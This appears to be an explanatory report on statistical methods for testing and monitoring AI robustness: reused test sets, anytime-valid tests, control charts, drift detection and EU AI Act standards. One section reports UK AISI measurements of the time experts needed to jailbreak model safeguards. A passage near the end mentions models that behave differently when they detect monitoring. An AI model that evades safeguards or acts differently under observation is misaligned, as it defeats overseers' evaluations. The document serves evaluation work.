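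A second version of the Ladder requires an improvement of one standard error, measured on the same items for both models, instead of a fixed step. Blum and Hardt, who call this test a heuristic, applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking barely changed. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so the trial shows that the Ladder does little damage to a reliable ranking, but not how much it improves one distorted by overfitting. Their simulated attack is better evidence of its benefit, because the Ladder kept the bias small while Kaggle's usual method did not.

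Developers can weaken the protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder is also poorly suited to approval tests, because if a retrained classifier has become worse in fog, its developers still see the score of an earlier version.

### Telling developers only the verdict

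A carmaker that needs only a verdict can tell its developers even less. Dwork and colleagues describe a second method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and limits how many times it can give one of the two answers.

Suppose the evaluators reuse the same 1,734 pairs in all five rounds, report only "not passed" after each failed round, and stop at the first pass. The developers could have written down in advance what they would do after each successive message. The photographs therefore can't influence which versions they submit, and a 1% risk per round still keeps the total risk at or below 5%. The carmaker needs 1,734 pairs instead of up to 8,670.

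Any further hint weakens this. If the evaluators also say whether a result was a clear failure or inconclusive, the developers can react differently to each sequence of messages, so a plan for five rounds can contain 31 different versions instead of five. The carmaker would then have to divide its 5% by 31. Reusing the same 1,734 signs has another drawback, even without hints. If the signs happen to be unusually hard to read in fog, a good classifier may fail on them every time.

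### Programmes with blind test data

The NIST programme with secret test data mentioned earlier is called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers contribute an unpublished data set and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to run in a closed environment (NIST, 2026). The programme started with one example model and three tests, which have 641 trials on images of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on human genome variants and 3,000 on public-safety events.

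According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the programme publishes results for all submitted systems and names the submitting organisations. This makes it harder for a company to show only its best attempt. A developer can still submit many versions and learn from their scores even if the test data is secret, so such programmes also need to limit submissions or feedback.

AITE's first tests measure performance on a task rather than robustness to a perturbation. NIST's *AITE FAQ* also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. A carmaker could use the same arrangement for robustness if an outside laboratory kept matched photographs of signs in clear weather and in fog.

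A developer that sends its model to an outside laboratory has to trust the laboratory with it, while evaluators who run their test on the developer's computers risk revealing their questions. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe Google DeepMind's attempt to avoid both problems with cryptographically secured computing environments. In the pilot, the AI auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's internal parameters and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. Developers in that position can't use the test items to repair the model, so they need other examples.

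### Tests that may stop at any time

Evaluators often want to check results as they come in and stop when the answer is clear, but with an ordinary test this raises the risk of a false pass. Suppose the carmaker wants to show that its classifier misreads fewer than 10% of signs in fog. An ordinary test with a 5% risk of a false pass requires 29 signs without a misreading, 46 with at most one, or 61 with at most two. If evaluators start with 29 signs, extend the test to 46 after one misreading and to 61 after two, they will about 9% of the time pass a classifier that actually misreads 10% of signs, and further extensions raise this risk again.

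An *anytime-valid* test stays within its error limit however often the evaluators check the results. One such test works like a series of bets against the claim that the classifier misreads at least 10% of signs. The score starts at 1. The evaluators multiply it by 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.056 for each sign the classifier reads correctly and by 0.5 for each misreading. If the score reaches 20, they stop and the classifier passes.

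The two factors compare how likely each result is at a misreading rate of 5% and at a rate of 10%. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the average factor per sign is

0.90 × (0.95/0.90) + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.

The bet is fair, so the average score stays at 1 whatever the evaluators do. If a share q of all such tests reached 20 and stopped there, those tests would contribute 20q to the average. Since no score can be negative, 20q can't exceed 1, so q is at most 1/20, or 5%. If the true misreading rate is above 10%, the average factor is below 1, so a false pass is even less likely.

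If the classifier misreads no signs, 56 correct readings are enough, because each multiplies the score by about 1.056 and together they bring it to just over 20. One misreading halves the score, so the classifier then needs 69 correct readings, or 70 signs in all.

| Misreadings so far | Signs needed, may stop at any time | Signs needed, number fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 29 |
| 1 | 70 | 46 |
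| 2 | 84 | 61 |

The table overstates how many more signs the anytime-valid test usually needs, because a fixed test with 29 signs would reject most good classifiers. If the true misreading rate is 5%, a fixed test needs about 180 signs for an 80% chance of passing. The anytime-valid test also takes about 180 signs on average, and about half of these tests end within 139. But some take much longer, and only about two-thirds have passed after 180 signs, compared with about 81% for the fixed test.

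The score may also never reach 20. It tends to shrink when the true misreading rate is above about 7.2%, so a classifier that misreads 8% of signs will probably never pass, even though it meets the objective. The carmaker should therefore set a maximum number of signs to test. Stopping there, or earlier because the money has run out, doesn't raise the risk of a false pass, but the carmaker can then conclude only that the classifier hasn't been shown to meet the objective.

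If the classifier stays the same, the evaluators can resume an interrupted test with new signs and continue from the old score. If the developers change the classifier, the evaluators have to start again at 1, because the old score may not apply to the new version. Each restart is another chance to pass, so the carmaker needs a stricter target if it plans to test several versions. For five versions, it can allow a 1% risk for each by raising the target from 20 to 100. A classifier that makes no misreadings then needs 86 correct readings to pass. The signs must still be a random sample from the conditions in the objective. The calculation no longer holds if the evaluators can choose to photograph the next sign in thinner fog.

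### Working rules for further rounds

The carmaker needs one set of items for fixing the model and another for judging it. Developers can examine every misreading in the first set and train the model on that set. They should learn only the verdict from the second set, and the evaluators should replace it if the developers learn more. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of benchmark challenges, so that after each round the old test set is used only for development. To keep the sets separate, the carmaker has to put all photographs of the same sign in the same set.

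Repeat assessments also need new attacks. If the developers have seen last round's sticker designs, those designs belong in the repair set. The new attackers should know the current defence and have at least as much time as the previous ones, since a lower attack success rate could otherwise result from less effort. Splitting the 5% over several rounds doesn't protect against a weak attack, because it accounts only for chance.

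The evaluators should also log every round when it begins, not when they know how it ended. An invented log might look like this.

| Round | Reason for the round | New pairs | Drop | Upper bound (99%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First test of version A | 1,734 | 4.2 points | 5.9 points | Inconclusive |
| 2 | Version B, retrained on the repair set | 600 | Not computed | Not computed | Abandoned, camera out of focus |
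| 3 | Version B, camera repaired | 1,734 | 3.0 points | 4.5 points | Pass |

Round 2 doesn't use up any of the 5% if the evaluators discovered the fault before they saw a score. If they noticed the fault only after a poor result, round 2 counts as a round, because they might not have looked for a fault after a good result. A reader who saw only round 3 couldn't check which of these happened.

Before round 1, the carmaker should write down how many rounds it will allow, the error limit for each, the maximum sample size, and what happens if no version passes. If it has divided the 5% equally over five rounds and all five fail, a sixth round at 1% would raise the total risk to as much as 6%. The carmaker can still run that round, but it has to report the higher figure.

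## Comparing robustness across versions and monitoring it in use

A log of assessment rounds records how one version passed. Buyers also want to know whether the next version is more robust, and whether the one they bought is still robust a year later. Answering either question requires comparing results from different times, and other things besides the model may have changed in between.

### Why a series of scores isn't a trend

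Developers often publish attack results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model. Suppose a chatbot developer reports that 10% of attacks succeeded against version A and, a year later, that 20% succeeded against version B. If the developer used stronger attacks the second time, and 30% of those succeed against version A, then version B is more robust against the stronger attacks despite its higher reported rate.

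| | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10% | 30% |
| Version B | Not tested | 20% |

On the same new attacks, the success rate fell from 30% against version A to 20% against version B, so robustness improved. Readers can't work this out from the two published figures, 10% for version A and 20% for version B. Those figures would have been the same if only 15% of the new attacks had succeeded against version A, and version B would then have been less robust.

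The most direct remedy is to re-test the old version whenever the test changes. Suppose the new test has 200 attacks, of which 30 work only on version A and 10 only on version B. The attack success rate is then 10 percentage points higher for version A, with a standard error of 3.1 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Re-testing requires the developer to keep the old version working. Outside evaluators who access a model over the internet can't re-test it once the provider withdraws it.

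Even a re-test can be unfair if attackers designed the new attacks for version B. An attacker who adapted to version A might succeed more than 30% of the time, so the true improvement may be larger than 10 points. A comparison on the old attacks tends to overstate the improvement if the developers trained version B to resist them. Spending the same effort on attacking each version is therefore fairer than using the same attacks on both.

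For fog and other accidental perturbations, evaluators can keep some items the same in every edition of the test. The invented carmaker might reuse 1,000 fog photographs each year and replace the rest. It would compare versions on the reused photographs and use the new ones to cover new sign designs. The developers must not see the reused photographs.

Evaluators can also estimate how much harder the new test is. A simple model gives each attack set a strength s and each version a resistance r, and assumes that the success rate p follows

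ln(p/(1 − p)) = s − r.

For version A, the left side is −2.20 with the old attacks and −0.85 with the new ones, so the new set is stronger by 1.35. For version B, it is −1.39 with the new attacks. Subtracting 1.35 gives −2.74 for the old ones, which corresponds to a success rate of about 6%. This estimate assumes that the new attacks are stronger by the same amount against both versions, which is false if version B's developers trained it specifically against the old ones. With more versions and editions, evaluators can fit all the strengths and resistances together, as in the mixed models described earlier, provided that enough versions were tested on more than one edition.

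Evaluators should number each edition of a test and report that number with every score. Using a new judge or allowing more attempts makes a new edition, just as adding new items does. Anyone who plots the scores should break the line wherever the edition changes.

### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures how long its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. They needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse on one model as on another released six months earlier, according to AISI's *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*, the online version of a December 2025 report. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours between model generations, and Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times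 as 10 minutes and 7 hours. AISI still found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested.

The model, its safeguards and the attackers' experience all changed between the two measurements. If the experts had become better at finding jailbreaks in those six months, the ratio underestimates how much the safeguards improved. AISI could check this by giving both models to new teams of similar skill.

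Chance also affects these figures, because the time to a first success varies widely. Suppose each figure came from a single search, and a search was equally likely to succeed in any minute. A 95% interval for the ratio of the average search times would then run from about 1 to about 1,600. With ten searches per model and the same observed ratio, it would run from about 16 to 99. Evaluators who publish such a series should therefore state how many searches they made and include those that ended without a jailbreak, since leaving them out makes the strongest safeguards look weaker than they are.

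The 40-fold increase applies to certain models and one category of request. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse take 5 hours, while those for other harmful content take 10 minutes. Models with public parameters are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. General capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so a buyer can't assume that a more capable version is harder to attack. Davies attributes the gains to developers' investment in safeguards. The UK government adds that protection still varies between companies.

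The number of hours needed to find a universal jailbreak also doesn't show how long the protection will last. Once someone has spent seven hours finding one and published it, the next attacker may need only minutes.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-3 asks for after release

The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods covers seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. The thresholds from the early stages still apply after release.

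| Stage | What ISO/IEC ask for |
|---|---|
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect data that represent actual use, and test the system against the thresholds used in validation, as often as the risk assessment demands |
| Continuous validation, for models that keep learning | Test the updated model on both the earlier and the current distribution of data, and keep the results |
| Re-evaluation, for example at midlife | Repeat the original validation and the later checks, and document how the model and its domain have changed |
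| Retirement | Make a final assessment for the benefit of the system's successor |

The first three are requirements and the last is a recommendation.

Keeping the same thresholds prevents an organisation from quietly relaxing its objective when results get worse, but monitoring may need a different test design. The carmaker validated its classifier on matched photographs of the same signs, but cars on the road seldom pass a sign in both clear weather and fog within a short time. It would have to compare different signs, which takes 1,873 photographs in each kind of weather, as calculated earlier. If it labels 500 randomly chosen signs a week and 5% of them are in fog, it gets 25 fog photographs a week and needs about 75 weeks. It should therefore collect extra photographs in fog.

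Models that keep learning must be tested on both old and new data because gains on one can hide losses on the other. Suppose a classifier continues to learn after the carmaker starts selling cars in a second country. Its accuracy rises from 85% to 93% on the new country's signs but falls from 95% to 90% on the old country's. If half of the test signs come from each country, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%, even though the classifier has become worse for drivers in the first country.

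A re-evaluation needs two sets of data to distinguish changes in the model from changes in the conditions where it is used. ISO/IEC require the organisation to reproduce the original validation and recommend that it also use data representing the domain at the time of the re-evaluation. If the classifier still reads 92% of the original fog photographs correctly but only 88% of recent ones, the drop is due to changed conditions. If the developers have also updated the classifier, the evaluators have to re-test the old version too.

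ISO/IEC don't specify how many tests per year a given level of risk requires, and NIST lists how often to monitor as an open question. The carmaker can choose a frequency by working out how much harm would accumulate before its monitoring raised an alarm.

### Control charts

Factories have long used *control charts* to detect when a process has changed. The carmaker labels 500 signs a week and plots the share that the classifier misreads. In validation the share was 4%. The usual alarm limit lies three standard errors above this baseline:

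0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96/500) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6%, which means an alarm at 34 or more misreadings. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs in about one week in 460.

Keeping false alarms this rare makes detection slow. If the failure rate rises to 6%, the chart raises an alarm in only about one week in four, so the average wait is four weeks, and there is a 10% chance of eight weeks without an alarm. A rise to 5% triggers an alarm in about one week in 22. If the carmaker's cars pass a million signs a week, a rise from 4% to 6% causes about 80,000 more misreadings in four weeks.

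A carmaker that finds this unacceptable can label more signs. With 2,000 a week, the limit falls to 5.3%, and a rise to 6% triggers an alarm in about nine weeks out of ten. Splitting the same 500 signs into daily results wouldn't help, because the limit for roughly 70 signs a day would be about 11%.

Alternatively, the carmaker can add up small excesses over several weeks in a *cumulative sum chart*. If x is the number of misreadings in a week, each week's total is

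S = max(0, previous S + x − 25).

The 25 is halfway between the 20 misreadings expected at 4% and the 30 expected at 6%. Suppose the alarm sounds when S reaches 12. If there are 32 misreadings one week and 33 the next, S rises to 7 and then 15, so the alarm sounds in the second week, although neither week would trigger the ordinary chart. On average, the chart of S detects a rise to 6% in a little over three weeks, and it raises about half as many false alarms as the ordinary chart.

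Both charts assume that the weekly error rate of a stable system changes only through sampling variation, but it also changes with the weather. Suppose the classifier misreads 3.8% of signs in clear weather and 8% in fog. Its overall error rate is about 4% when 5% of signs are in fog, and about 5.5% in a November when 40% are. The chart may then raise an alarm even though the classifier has become no less accurate in either kind of weather.

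The overall error rate can also hide a failure. If the classifier's error rate in fog doubles to 16% and 5% of signs are seen in fog, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. The carmaker can avoid both problems by keeping a separate chart for fog, with its own sample. Weighting the conditions by fixed shares would prevent the November alarm but could still hide the failure in fog.

### Drift tests and harmful changes

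Labelling 500 signs a week takes a lot of work, so evaluators also look for changes in the inputs. A *drift test* compares recent inputs with those from validation and needs no correct answers. For example, if 5% of validation photographs show fog, 45 foggy photographs in a week's 500 are about four standard errors more than expected. The carmaker can then tell that conditions have changed before anyone labels the signs.

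A drift test doesn't measure whether a change in the inputs does any harm. With a million photographs, a shift in average brightness of a hundredth of a standard deviation is ten standard errors, so the test would detect it even if it had no effect on the classifier. A drift test can also miss a harmful change. If a country changes its law so that the sign at the entrance to a town means a speed limit of 30 instead of 50, the photographs look the same as before, but a classifier trained under the old law gives the wrong limit.

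Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore recommend an alarm only when the model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. They also want to check the results continuously without raising the probability of a false alarm. Their method works as follows:

1. Evaluators compute an upper confidence bound for the error rate under the original conditions.
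2. They add the tolerance, which gives the alarm line.
3. As labelled results arrive from use, they update a lower bound for the error rate in use. The bound is anytime-valid, like the test described earlier.
4. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the line.

If each bound has an error probability of 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on small images with artificial fog. Their model returned a set of possible labels for each image, designed to include the correct one at least 90% of the time, and they treated a drop of 5 points as harmful. Of three strengths of fog, only the thickest consistently triggered the alarm. Fog did less harm when they let the model return larger sets. On handwritten digits, a small network handled several kinds of distortion but failed when the digits were moved sideways or up and down,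 a change people would hardly notice. So looking at the inputs is a poor way to judge how harmful a change is.

The uncertainty in the original error rate makes the method cautious. Suppose the carmaker measured its 4% error rate on 1,000 photographs and allows a rise of one point. The upper bound on the original rate is about 5.4%, so the alarm line is 6.4%, and a classifier whose error rate has risen to 6% will probably never trigger it. With 20,000 validation photographs the line would be 5.3%, so a larger validation test also improves later monitoring.

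If conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good period dilutes a recent failure. Suppose the rate was 4% for 50 weeks and then rose to 6%. With an equal number of signs each week and the alarm line at 5.3%, the average would take another 93 weeks to cross the line. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a remedy, which is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. A false alarm is then certain eventually, but if each test has a 1% error probability and a new one starts every week, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 100 weeks.

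Detection time also depends on the size of the change. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is shorter when the model's error increases more. Monitoring will therefore detect a classifier that suddenly fails in fog much sooner than one that gradually gets worse.

### Delayed and missing labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method works with labels that arrive late, but its alarm is also late. If the carmaker's staff need six weeks to label a photograph, a chart with an average wait of four weeks raises its alarm, on average, ten weeks after the failure begins. In the meantime, staff can use a drift test to decide when to label the most recent photographs first. The carmaker should keep those photographs out of the weekly chart because they are not a random sample.

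*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses the shortage of labels. Prediction-powered methods supplement a few human labels with many machine-produced ones, and use the human labels to correct the machine's errors. Suppose a second program estimates that the classifier misread 5% of a week's signs. In a random sample of 100 of those signs, the program flags six misreadings and people find eight. The carmaker would add the two-point difference to the 5% and estimate 7%. Because the correction relies on only 100 human labels, it is less precise when the program often errs, and such a program saves little labelling work.

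Drivers' complaints are no substitute for a random sample. Participants in workshops that CAISI held in 2025 warned that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or answer only if they are unhappy. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies attended the workshops. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report published in March, combines participants' comments with a review of 87 papers.

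Participants described a shortage of reliable correct answers to test against, and difficulty detecting drift and tracking performance over long periods. They also asked whether organisations had established a baseline, and called for thresholds that trigger a review or a correction. One said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly. The carmaker should settle this before release. It could decide, for example, that an alarm leads to a check of the labels within two days, and that a confirmed rise in misreadings switches off automatic braking for speed limits.

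Conversations with language models may contain private information, so reviewers can't always read them to check the answers. Rao and colleagues also cite research on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being monitored or tested. Such models may perform differently in use than in the laboratory, even if the questions are equally hard.

Rao and colleagues document these problems but don't prescribe methods. They say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring are still at an early stage, which is consistent with a field where control charts and sequential tests exist but few organisations have the labels to run them.

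### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it consistently throughout their life cycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers can achieve through backup systems or plans for failing safely. If a system keeps learning, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. Systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, including through adversarial examples and manipulated training data.

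The EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness. A non-binding guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests how providers might test for it. In one example, a system classifies reports as true or false, and the evaluators change 5% of the words in each report at random to measure how much its output varies. AESIA also points to recital 75 of the Act, which mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it is outside predetermined boundaries. A car that hands control to the driver in thick fog does something similar.

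The carmaker is a special case because, under Article 2, the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws. The European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it adopts further rules under these laws.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the dates for other providers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

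Providers who follow a *harmonised standard*, a European standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, can presume they meet the corresponding requirements. The number of the robustness standard has changed. AESIA's guide refers to prEN 18229-2, which then covered both accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official data sheet from Luxembourg, reports that by July 2026 Part 2 dealt with transparency, and Parts 1 and 3 with logging and human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4.

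Robustness is now the subject of Part 5 of the standard. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project page of the German standards institute (DIN), gives the planned number as DIN EN 18229-5 and the project's start date as August 4, 2026. The first duties apply just under 16 months after that date. Searching for the standard by subject is more reliable than searching by title, because DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency.

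Deliberate attacks also come under a separate draft, prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. The May version of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is out for comment among the national standards bodies. A provider that tests a high-risk system against both fog and attacks with stickers will therefore probably need both standards.
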